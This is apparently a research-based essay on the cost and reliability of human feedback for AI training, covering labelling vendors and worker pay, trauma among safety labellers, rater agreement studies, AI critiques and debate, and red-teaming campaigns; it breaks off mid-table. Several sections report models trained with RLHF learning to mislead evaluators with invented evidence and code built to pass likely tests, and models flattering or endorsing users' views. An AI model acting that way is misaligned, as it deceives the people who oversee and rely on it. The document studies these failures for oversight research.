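Laboratories pay for rubrics because comparisons are a crude signal. Dzieza and Field write that a model trained on preferences can learn to tell users they have made an excellent point more easily than it learns to check facts. When experts judge the answers, the model's answers often just sound more expert. A rubric lists what a good answer needs, and a developer can reuse it to score a model's attempts. Mercor reported that training Qwen3.5, a large Chinese open model, on 1,928 tasks written by specialists raised its score on a separate set of 480 tasks from 16 to 27 per cent.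 Mercor sells the tasks, but the result helps explain why buyers accept the price.

In February 2026 Chetan Rane, who runs Scale's products for agents and training environments, told Kantrowitz that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. The figure measures work, not spending, and it comes from someone who sells training environments. It also does not show how much of the work still involves preference comparisons, because RLHF is itself a kind of reinforcement learning.

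Laboratories still buy comparisons. Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, told Dzieza and Field that they keep buying more of the older kinds of data as well as the newer ones, and that the different kinds complement each other. Chen sells both, and no laboratory has published how its spending is split between them. Even a tenth of a $1 billion budget, if spent on preference data, would cover the pay for about 2.2 million half-hour expert judgements, almost nine times the number of votes in the largest open dataset.

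The specialist market may still do little for safety. Vendors told Dzieza and Field that demand is strongest for work that is both valuable and easy to verify. Software engineering comes first, followed by finance and consulting. Legal work is also in demand but is harder to verify. Deciding whether a model handled a dangerous request well is closer to legal judgement than to checking whether code runs, so safety teams may find fewer suitable workers and ready-made products available.

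### From general labellers to specialists

Early data labelling required little training. Around 2010, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled pictures of cats and dogs for pennies. Developers of self-driving cars then needed boxes drawn around stop signs and traffic cones, and Scale organised that work through a platform called Remotasks. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* reports that Scale and similar vendors hired contractors in poorer countries for fairly simple jobs.

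Chatbots created a need for labellers with expertise, since judging medical advice, for example, takes medical training. Surge grew by recruiting labellers more selectively than Scale and paying them more. Its founder, Edwin Chen, had bought data while working at Google, Twitter and Facebook, and blamed the data's poor quality on vendors who paid very little to people without the relevant background.

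Mercor started in 2023 as a service for hiring software engineers overseas. In early 2024 Scale asked it for 1,200 engineers to produce training data. After some of them complained about missing pay, Mercor's founders decided to sell directly to the AI laboratories. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale and hired its chief executive, and rival laboratories moved their orders elsewhere. Mercor gained more business, and demand tripled overnight at Handshake, a careers network that had just begun selling expert data. Scale later won back some of that work and now advertises more than 700,000 graduates.

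Published pay rates give a rough idea of the change. Billy Perrigo reported the lowest well-documented rate for safety work in a January 2023 TIME article about Kenyan workers labelling text for OpenAI.

| Work | Hourly pay | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| General labelling in poorer countries | Often little more than $1 | Sixth Tone |
| Labelling toxic text in Kenya, 2021–22 | About $1.32 to $2 after tax | Perrigo's reporting in TIME |
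| Work on Surge's platform, 2025 | About $30 | Dzieza and Field |
| Mathematics for Scale's Outlier | $50 for writing problems, $25 for reviewing them | A worker's account in circe |
| Specialist work for Mercor, 2025 | $95 on average | Company claim in *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* |

The rows describe different jobs in different countries, so they do not show that any one group of workers got a pay rise. Vendors added a better-paid tier of work, while low-paid labelling continued. The next section discusses whether the specialists also give better judgements.

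### Unpaid time and the vendor's share

Advertised rates can overstate what workers earn. A friend of circe's spent two hours on unpaid training before starting at Outlier, which advertised $50 an hour. About half of the tasks were reviews, which paid a lower rate. Someone who did ten hours of paid work, split evenly between the two rates, would average about $31 an hour including the training time.

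Outlier also paid nothing for a problem that the model solved too quickly, so a worker could spend an unpaid hour looking for one the model couldn't solve. As models improve, that search takes longer, and under this arrangement the worker isn't paid for the extra time. The job ended when Outlier closed the friend's account for an unspecified violation. This is one person's experience, told by someone close to him, but workers have made similar complaints in court.

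Scale and Surge both face lawsuits in California over wages. One suit against Surge alleges that it required unpaid training, ended projects without warning, and failed to pay for overtime and breaks. Surge says the suit has no merit, and the case has gone to arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so the public may never see the evidence.

The best figures for the vendor's share come from Mercor. The Information obtained a financial document for its report *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. A Chinese summary of it, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), reports that Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. If that ratio applies to the average rate of $95 an hour, laboratories pay about $142 an hour.

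circe writes that laboratories are willing to pay more than 100 times the advertised $50, which would be over $5,000 an hour. The essay gives no source for this, and Mercor's accounts point to a far smaller markup. The markup may grow, however. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from about 27 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 56 per cent by 2030.

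A high hourly rate also does not always mean a high income. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is an average of about $930 a week each, or ten hours' work at $95. The daily total is plausible, since Mercor's revenue in June was running at $2 billion a year, and two-thirds of that is $3.7 million a day. For most contractors this is probably part-time work, and it can stop suddenly because vendors depend on a few customers. Appen, an older Australian vendor, got 80 per cent of its revenue from five technology companies, and its market value has fallen by 97 per cent since August 2020.

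### The human cost of safety labelling

Some safety work requires people to read the material that a model should not produce. In November 2021 OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. Perrigo reported that about three dozen workers in Kenya did the labelling, under contracts worth around $200,000 in total. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home between 11 and 16 per cent. Sama said the fee also had to cover managers, benefits and other costs.

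Workers told Perrigo they had to read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the number at 70. All four workers he interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions of a scene he had read. Sama provided counselling, but the workers said the sessions were rare and did not help. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that detects toxic text, so they were not preference data. Preference raters can face similar exposure to harmful text, though, because a rater who has to pick the more harmful of two replies must read both.

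In July 2023 former Sama workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate. In January 2025 contractors sued Scale in California, alleging psychological harm from work that included writing prompts about violence and abuse. Scale replied that it warns workers about sensitive content, lets them opt out at any time and offers health and wellness programmes. An opt-out protects workers less if refusing a task means losing the day's pay. Anthropic also took precautions with its 2022 red team.

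The strongest medical evidence concerns content moderators, who do a related job. In a Kenyan court case against Meta and Sama, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. They had all joined a lawsuit and had reviewed images and videos as well as text, so the rate among people who label text for AI training could be quite different. Still, the diagnoses make it hard to dismiss the Kenyan labellers' accounts as isolated complaints.

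In 2025 an international alliance of moderators' unions called for limits on daily exposure to disturbing material, realistic quotas, and mental health care that continues after the job ends. These protections would make safety data more expensive. If a developer pays for an eight-hour shift but limits disturbing material to four hours, each judgement of that material costs twice as much in wages, unless the worker can do other useful work for the rest of the shift.

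## Experiments on rater agreement and expertise

Developers who pay more for judgements expect better ones. To find out how well raters judge, researchers measure how often they agree with one another or with specialists. They also show raters outputs with known faults and count how many of the faults they catch. Agreement is cheaper to measure, but it can mislead because raters may agree on a wrong answer.

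### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two people give the same answer. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all comparisons, so 60 per cent is only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Correcting for chance matters a great deal for safety labels, because harmful outputs are often rare. Suppose two raters each mark 5 per cent of replies as harmful. Even if they chose those replies at random, they would agree on 90.5 per cent of all replies, since both would call most replies safe. If they actually agree on 92 per cent, kappa is only 0.16.

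Studies with several raters or numerical scales use related measures. Krippendorff's alpha is also 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the items rather than between the raters.

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63 per cent of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor compared with two OpenAI projects. The corresponding figure for the summarisation project was 72 per cent, and the contractors who judged outputs for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online to judge pairs from Anthropic's public dataset, and their judgements matched the original labels only 56 per cent of the time.

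| Judgements compared | Agreement | Kappa, if chance agreement is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries: one rater and the researchers | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT: contractors with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
| Anthropic conversations: crowdworkers and researchers | 63% | 0.26 |
| Anthropic conversations: new raters and the original labels | 56% | 0.12 |

Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. OpenAI trained its raters to compare short summaries of a single post and regularly checked their answers against the researchers' own. Anthropic's workers judged open-ended conversations on any subject and decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample of about 320 comparisons was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. OpenAI's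 researchers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time on summaries, so their raters may have been close to the highest agreement possible on that task.

Agreement also depends on how similar the two replies are. As models improve, raters see more pairs of good replies, which are harder to tell apart, so agreement may fall even if the raters are just as careful.

### Mistakes, values and unsettled preferences

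Two people may choose differently because one of them made a mistake, because they value different things, or because they have no settled preference.

A majority vote of three of OpenAI's summary raters agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for a single rater. If the raters had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have raised agreement to 81 per cent. Errors the raters shared or inconsistency among the researchers could explain the shortfall.

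When people value different things, a majority vote shows which side had more raters. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate 150 prompts for harm, on a scale from 0 (a question about the weather) to 100 (a question about trafficking children). The researchers chose mostly borderline prompts, and ratings varied more for prompts of moderate to high harm. For example, one prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

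People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. But raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 7 per cent when the analysis included interactions between traits. Features of the prompts explained 27 per cent. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation lay between prompts, which limited how much the traits could explain. Even so, a developer who recruited a balanced mix of people would see a good deal of disagreement within each group.

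Some of that disagreement may come from people with no settled view. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question again months later. They answered to be cooperative, or to avoid seeming ignorant.

Wu used a technique from psychology to test whether raters notice when their choices are swapped. Participants picked the better of two AI replies and explained their choice on the next page. In a fifth of the trials, that page presented the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant chose a reply linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

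Participants who missed a swap may still have had reasons for their first choice. They may have forgotten the wording or trusted the page, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice. But a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a label reflects what the rater thinks, so developers cannot rely on written justifications to check label quality.

### Raters who contradict themselves

A more direct test is to have the same person judge the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such cases in two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms contains the harm ratings collected by Li and colleagues. The researchers used a language model to find cases where one person had rated two items with nearly the same meaning. They counted a pair as inconsistent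 if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36 per cent) were inconsistent. The rate for PRISM is less certain, because the main analysis found 20 per cent (136 of 683 pairs) but a robustness check on a much larger pool found about 55 per cent.

The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. They judged 25 of these to be "non-attitudes", where the content gave people no reason to prefer anything. For example, one person scored the same cheerful answer to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed another 14 as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. One person gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, and may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other.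 Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, and one looked like a real opinion that was still forming.

These proportions apply only to ratings already known to be inconsistent, and they depend on the researchers' judgment of which content could support a preference. Random scores for greetings also matter little for safety.

The second consistency test did concern harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in PluriHarms. Three pairs made the same request in different words. When the same person rated both prompts, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases, but in 17 per cent they differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to the same request in other technical terms. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, but in 8 per cent of cases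 the person rated it more than 15 points lower than the other. Seven pairs is a small sample, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse.

The researchers measured how rater inconsistency affects majority labels. They gave each rater an inconsistency ratio by taking the variance of the person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or child harm, and dividing it by the variance expected in random sets of the same size from that person's ratings. They then split the raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They also drew five raters at a time for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50 for harm. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed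 it on 11.

Ghafouri and colleagues summarise these results more strongly, writing that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points. But 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half as much. The 18.6 per cent matches only the sum of the 17 and 11 flips. Removing the inconsistent raters accounts for 17 of these, which would still change the harm label for 11 per cent of prompts.

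The inconsistency ratio may also make careful raters look inconsistent. PluriHarms includes mild and severe prompts on the same theme, and a person who distinguishes between them will have more varied ratings within the theme than a person who scores everything about child harm near 100. If some of the apparently inconsistent raters were making this distinction, that could also help explain why they seemed more lenient.

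Screening raters by background would not solve inconsistency, because demographic and psychological traits barely predicted it. Repeating questions is more promising, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items would add only $250 to a $5,000 labelling job.

Inconsistent choices can still carry usable information. Someone who picks A over B three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent by scoring A 1.1 higher than B. With enough comparisons, a reward model can learn this preference even though the person sometimes picks B. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument when a person's choices vary because they think of different relevant considerations each time. They reject it when the person has no preference, or when the choices depend on the wording or order of the options, since the reward model may then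 learn to respond to those features.

Defenders of current practice can reply that a richer statistical model could estimate each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty. Such a model works best when errors are random, but inconsistent raters in PluriHarms leaned towards lower harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether filtering or reweighting raters produces a better reward model.

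### Errors that raters miss

A rater can be consistent and still miss the same flaw every time. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people working for OpenAI to find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Those who also saw criticisms written by a model found about 50 per cent more flaws than those working alone. This means the unaided raters missed about a third of the flaws that people could recognise with help.

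RLHF can make this problem worse, because it rewards whatever raters approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

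The researchers trained small models in the usual way, without trying to make them deceptive. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on public votes for chatbot replies. After RLHF, evaluators approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models were hardly any more accurate.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors before RLHF | Evaluators' errors after RLHF |
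|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from public votes | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the worst case, the readers did worse than chance. They accepted the model's wrong answers 65 per cent of the time, up from 41 per cent. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with subtle errors about cause and effect. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the tests people were likely to try.

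One weakness of the programming result is that the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. The setup therefore imitated hurried reviewers reasonably well, but it imitated a company with a proper test suite less well.

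A reward model can also prefer a convincing mistake even when no policy has been trained to exploit it. In one of Anthropic's test examples, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply is an admission of ignorance, and the other confidently gives the wrong number of electors and the wrong number needed to win. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models strongly preferred the second. People had written both replies, so they differed from the model-written text used in training. But in all three of its most confident errors on that test, the reward model favoured a polished but misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. Human evaluators use similar shortcuts. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessing AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

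### Specialists and lay raters

Lay raters can miss a fault even when asked about it. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two clinically trained annotators checked whether the replies endorsed the user's view of events, for example by agreeing with a harsh judgement of someone else. Ninety-four US adults answered simplified versions of the same questions, with about three people judging each reply.

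A majority of the lay raters caught 18 of the 30 endorsements that both trained annotators had marked (60 per cent). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between 42 and 75 per cent. The lay raters seldom reported endorsements that were not there. They also rated the friend's and the therapist's replies as about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4, although the friend endorsed users' views more often across the full set of nearly 9,000 replies. Training a model on comparisons based on these impressions would do little to discourage it from endorsing users' views.

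Endorsing a user's view can be appropriate, since some users really have been treated badly. The trained annotators were also an imperfect standard, with a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's view.

Other comparisons show wide gaps between crowdworkers and trained judges. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers and experts had a median agreement of 0.33 on weighted kappa, a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. The crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy, so adding more crowdworkers would have left the average too high. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that crowdworkers' agreement with human coders averaged an alpha of only 0.20 on text-labelling tasks from 14 research papers.

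In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated the same chatbots on medical advice. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians judged them more accurate and complete. But with Gemini, laypeople placed more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate. The groups were small, but the results suggest that how well lay ratings track accuracy depends on the model.

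*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, had people choose between two chatbots called Verity and Max. People with more education chose Verity 64 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for those with less. Several participants felt that a consultation without a prescription had little value, and one found Verity "too passive". Training a chatbot on such preferences might make it recommend drugs too readily.

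Special/expert raters do not always agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health, after practising with the rating scales together for 90 minutes. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across eight qualities. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. Ratings deviated by about 0.60 points on a five-point scale for replies about suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

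Interviews traced the differences to the psychiatrists' clinical philosophies. One psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply might stop the person from seeking help. The third wanted replies to consider the user's culture and to state plainly that the user was talking to an AI. This third psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the replies a 2 for how well they explained the AI's limits. The first psychiatrist gave a 4 for this in 170 cases, and the third gave a 2 in 163 of them.

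Some of this disagreement would disappear if the psychiatrists compared replies instead of scoring them. If one person gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, they disagree on every score, but neither prefers one reply to another. Other differences would remain. The correlation between scores for empathy and for explaining limits was 0.90 for one psychiatrist and 0.05 for another. Given one warm reply and one with a clear disclaimer, they could easily choose differently.

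Raters agree more when the questions are narrower. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a structured rubric to rate a chatbot's behaviour as best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful. Their inter-rater reliability was about 0.77. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), researchers worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write criteria for replies to people showing signs of psychosis, and non-specialist raters reached substantial agreement using them. A developer might therefore get more from specialists by paying them to write the criteria than to judge every reply. But a rubric can also hide disagreement. If it requires every reply to mention that the user is talking to an AI, raters will agree on that point because the rubric's writers have already decided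 it, even if specialists still dispute it.

### Critiques and debate

Models can point out faults for raters to check, which should help because confirming a bug on line 40 of a program is easier than finding it. Saunders and colleagues tested model-written critiques on summaries that people had written to mislead. Raters with the critiques found the planted flaws 50 per cent more often than those without.

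OpenAI later applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of programs. On code containing naturally occurring model errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, and most of that data did not involve code.

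CriticGPT also invented bugs, which could lead a reviewer to reject correct work. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. Human reviewers were therefore useful for filtering out false criticisms, even though they were worse than the model at finding bugs. But each false alarm takes time to dismiss, which adds to the cost of a comparison.

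Raters sometimes can't tell whether a critique is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses debate between AI systems as a possible response. In experiments, debate has helped judges who could not see a passage that the debaters could quote, but its benefits have often been small or absent when judges could see everything. Some of the earlier gains probably came from supplying missing evidence, so those gains don't show that debate helps people spot bad reasoning.

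Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when debate works. Their judges were weaker AI models, so the results may not carry over to people. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. In the debate condition, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of debaters and judges. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and the gain came mainly from rejecting wrong ones. The other two pairings showed no clear benefit.

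Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked the answer much less often once there was a critic. Human raters could make the same mistake if they treat an assistant's opinion as a reason to stop checking. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. If people respond the same way, a developer could pay them to read one good critique instead of a long debate.

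### Which failures money can fix

Extra time would fix many of the errors in Wen and colleagues' reading task. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so ordinary readers could find them. The evaluators had three minutes, but reading 3,750 words takes about 16 minutes at a normal pace. Three full readings of each passage would take about 16 times as much labour as one hurried judgement. Full test suites, which averaged 34 tests per problem, would similarly help with the programming task, and both remedies would add large but predictable costs.

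Trained raters and specialists can catch faults that other people miss because they don't know what to look for. Developers can also pay to repeat questions, to identify unreliable answers, and for critics to point out likely errors. Spending is less useful for disputes like the one between the psychiatrists. A developer can pay for more opinions or a clearer rubric, but still has to decide which clinical philosophy the model should follow. Spending more also can't reveal a preference if the rater doesn't have one.

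The hardest case is an output that no available person can judge, even with plenty of time and help. An AI critic might still find the fault, but it has to explain the fault in a way that someone can check. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even their large models could recognise flaws they did not put into words, and saw no clear trend towards closing this gap as models grew. Elasky and colleagues cite simulations of several oversight methods, including debate, in which success rates fell as the supervised system became stronger.

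Researchers cannot directly count how many such faults raters miss. Wen and colleagues could measure raters' errors only because they had the correct answers, and Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic problems so that they would have them too. Developers can also plant faults in difficult work and see whether raters find them, as Saunders and colleagues did with misleading summaries. This only works for faults that somebody already understands.

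## Red-teaming campaigns and the cost of adversarial prompts

Raters can penalise a dangerous reply only if they see one, and ordinary requests seldom produce one. A model that would help someone make a weapon may respond well to requests for recipes or holiday plans, so comparing those replies will not reveal the fault. Developers therefore pay red-teamers to write adversarial prompts that provoke dangerous replies.

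### Rare failures

If a model gives a dangerous reply to one ordinary prompt in 10,000, and raters compare two replies to each prompt, about one comparison in 5,000 would include a dangerous reply. Lee and colleagues estimate that each comparison costs 67 cents, so finding one with a dangerous reply would cost about $3,350. Finding a thousand would take 5 million comparisons, 20 times as many as the largest open dataset contains, and cost $3.35 million.

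Random prompts are a poor way to confirm that a model is safe. A model that gives a dangerous reply to one in 10,000 prompts has a 37 per cent chance of giving none in a test of 10,000. A developer would have to try about 30,000 prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. If the public sent the model 100 million prompts, it would give about 10,000 dangerous replies at that rate.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built to stop a story-writing model from producing passages in which characters are injured. To test four versions of the filter, contractors labelled 100,033 randomly drawn story continuations, each at least twice. Only 2,447 contained an injury, and each version missed two or three of those. Even with more than 200,000 labels, there were too few misses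 to tell the best version from the worst.

Someone who sets out to cause a failure can find one much faster. If one attempt in three succeeds, a red-teamer finds as many failures in three conversations as in 10,000 ordinary prompts. The failures may differ in kind, since red-teamers try things that ordinary users never would. But people who want to misuse a model will also try those things, and keep trying after the first refusal, so a failure that is rare in ordinary use may not be rare for them.

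### Anthropic's 2022 campaign

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) documents a campaign in which 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. Of these workers, 307 were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations and could finish at least ten an hour, which put their pay at or above California's $15 minimum wage. The Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

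Workers wrote a short description of each planned attack, then chatted with the model for about four turns, trying to get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The researchers suggested some topics, but mostly asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one subject per conversation. After each message, workers saw two replies, which doubled the chance of catching a harmful one, and picked the more harmful of the two.

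At the end of each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings they succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. The researchers then had three other people review each of 1,000 conversations with the largest models. Agreement among the worker and the three reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. The reviewers agreed somewhat better among themselves, at 0.55. The 35 per cent figure and any costs calculated from it therefore depend a good deal on who is judging.

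About 50 workers, or 15 per cent of the total, made about 80 per cent of the 38,961 attacks. Some workers were much better than others at drawing out harmful replies. Some also used templates, sending the same sentence repeatedly with a word or two changed. Mechanical Turk paid by the task, so repetition was a quick way to earn more. The number of distinct attack ideas is therefore far lower than the total.

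### Gaps in the attacks

Reviewers sorted the sample of 1,000 conversations by subject. The most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing (such as lying and cheating), and bullying. Terrorism, self-harm and child abuse were less common. Workers seem to have chosen the harms that came to mind most easily, which are not always the most serious.

Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks on the models' coding ability in their dataset, although the models had been trained partly on Python code and could conceivably have written malicious programs. In informal testing, they also discovered a type of successful attack that was missing from the dataset. They had kept their instructions to red-teamers loose to encourage creativity, and acknowledged that mentioning code might have prompted some attacks of that kind. A list of topics would have filled the gaps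 they knew about, but people working through a list may be less likely to find anything unexpected.

The researchers also doubted whether workers could judge some of the replies. Some workers asked how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, but someone without knowledge of weapons or chemistry can't tell working instructions from nonsense. They would probably pick the reply that sounds more dangerous, and the reward model would learn to penalise alarming language more than useful detail. The researchers suggested hiring outside organisations with the relevant knowledge. The shortage of expert raters therefore affects red teaming too, because the attacker needs specialist knowledge as well as the ingenuity to get past the model's training.

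Workers also had to read the model outputs they provoked. Anthropic warned them about the content, let them choose their own topics and encouraged breaks. The reviewers, who had not chosen the topics they read about, could preview a conversation and skip it. They earned at least $20 an hour however much they reviewed, because trust-and-safety professionals had advised Anthropic that quotas add to the stress. In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 out of 4. The survey was optional, so it may have missed people who disliked the work. Paying by the hour is kinder to workers and discourages template attacks, but the developer also pays for hours in which they produce little.

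### Whether RLHF made models harder to attack

The campaign compared four kinds of model, each in three sizes. One was a plain language model with a single example conversation to imitate. Another had 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations. A third drafted 16 replies and showed the worker the two that a reward model scored as least harmful. The last was trained with RLHF.

According to the reward model's harmlessness scores, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other three kinds of model showed no such trend. At the largest size, the RLHF model scored as well as the model that drafted 16 replies, which was the hardest to attack overall. The drafting model tended to resist attacks by being evasive.

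The result is encouraging for RLHF, but Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that the RLHF models could be expected to score well because they were trained to earn high scores from this kind of reward model. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size. Safety training lowered the average harmfulness of replies, but many harmful ones remained.

### The price of a successful attack

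Workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attempt. At a success rate of 35 per cent, each successful attack cost about $4.30 to $5.40. If the pay per attempt stays the same, halving the success rate doubles the cost per success.

| Success rate | Attempts per success | Workers' pay per success |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (Anthropic's campaign) | About 3 | $4.30 to $5.40 |
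| 10% | 10 | $15 to $19 |
| 1% | 100 | $150 to $190 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $1,500 to $1,900 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | $15,000 to $19,000 |

These figures cover only the workers' pay. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that engineers' time and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold, from $60,000 to $600,000 or more. At $600,000, each success cost about $44. Specialists would also cost more. At $95 an hour, the average Mercor reports for its contractors, a specialist who held ten conversations an hour would cost $9.50 per conversation, or $27 per success at the same success rate.

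The cost could rise faster than the table suggests, because breaking a model that resists short attacks may take longer conversations and more skilled attackers. It could also rise more slowly if attackers learn from one another or use better tools. A failed attempt can still produce useful preference data, since a rater can prefer one refusal to another, but the reward model learns very little if the two refusals are nearly identical.

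A successful attack does not guarantee a useful comparison, because both replies may be equally harmful. The developer can often fix this by generating more replies to the same prompt until one is safe, which costs much less than finding the prompt.

### Time per attack before and after training

Ziegler and colleagues measured how much harder attacks become once a system has trained on earlier ones. Their filter read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and had to block the fourth if someone was injured in it. Contractors looked for examples of injuries that the filter would let through. The researchers trained the filter on those examples, on rewordings by the language model GPT-3, and on examples that contractors wrote with a tool that showed which words most affected the filter's decision and suggested replacements.

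| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
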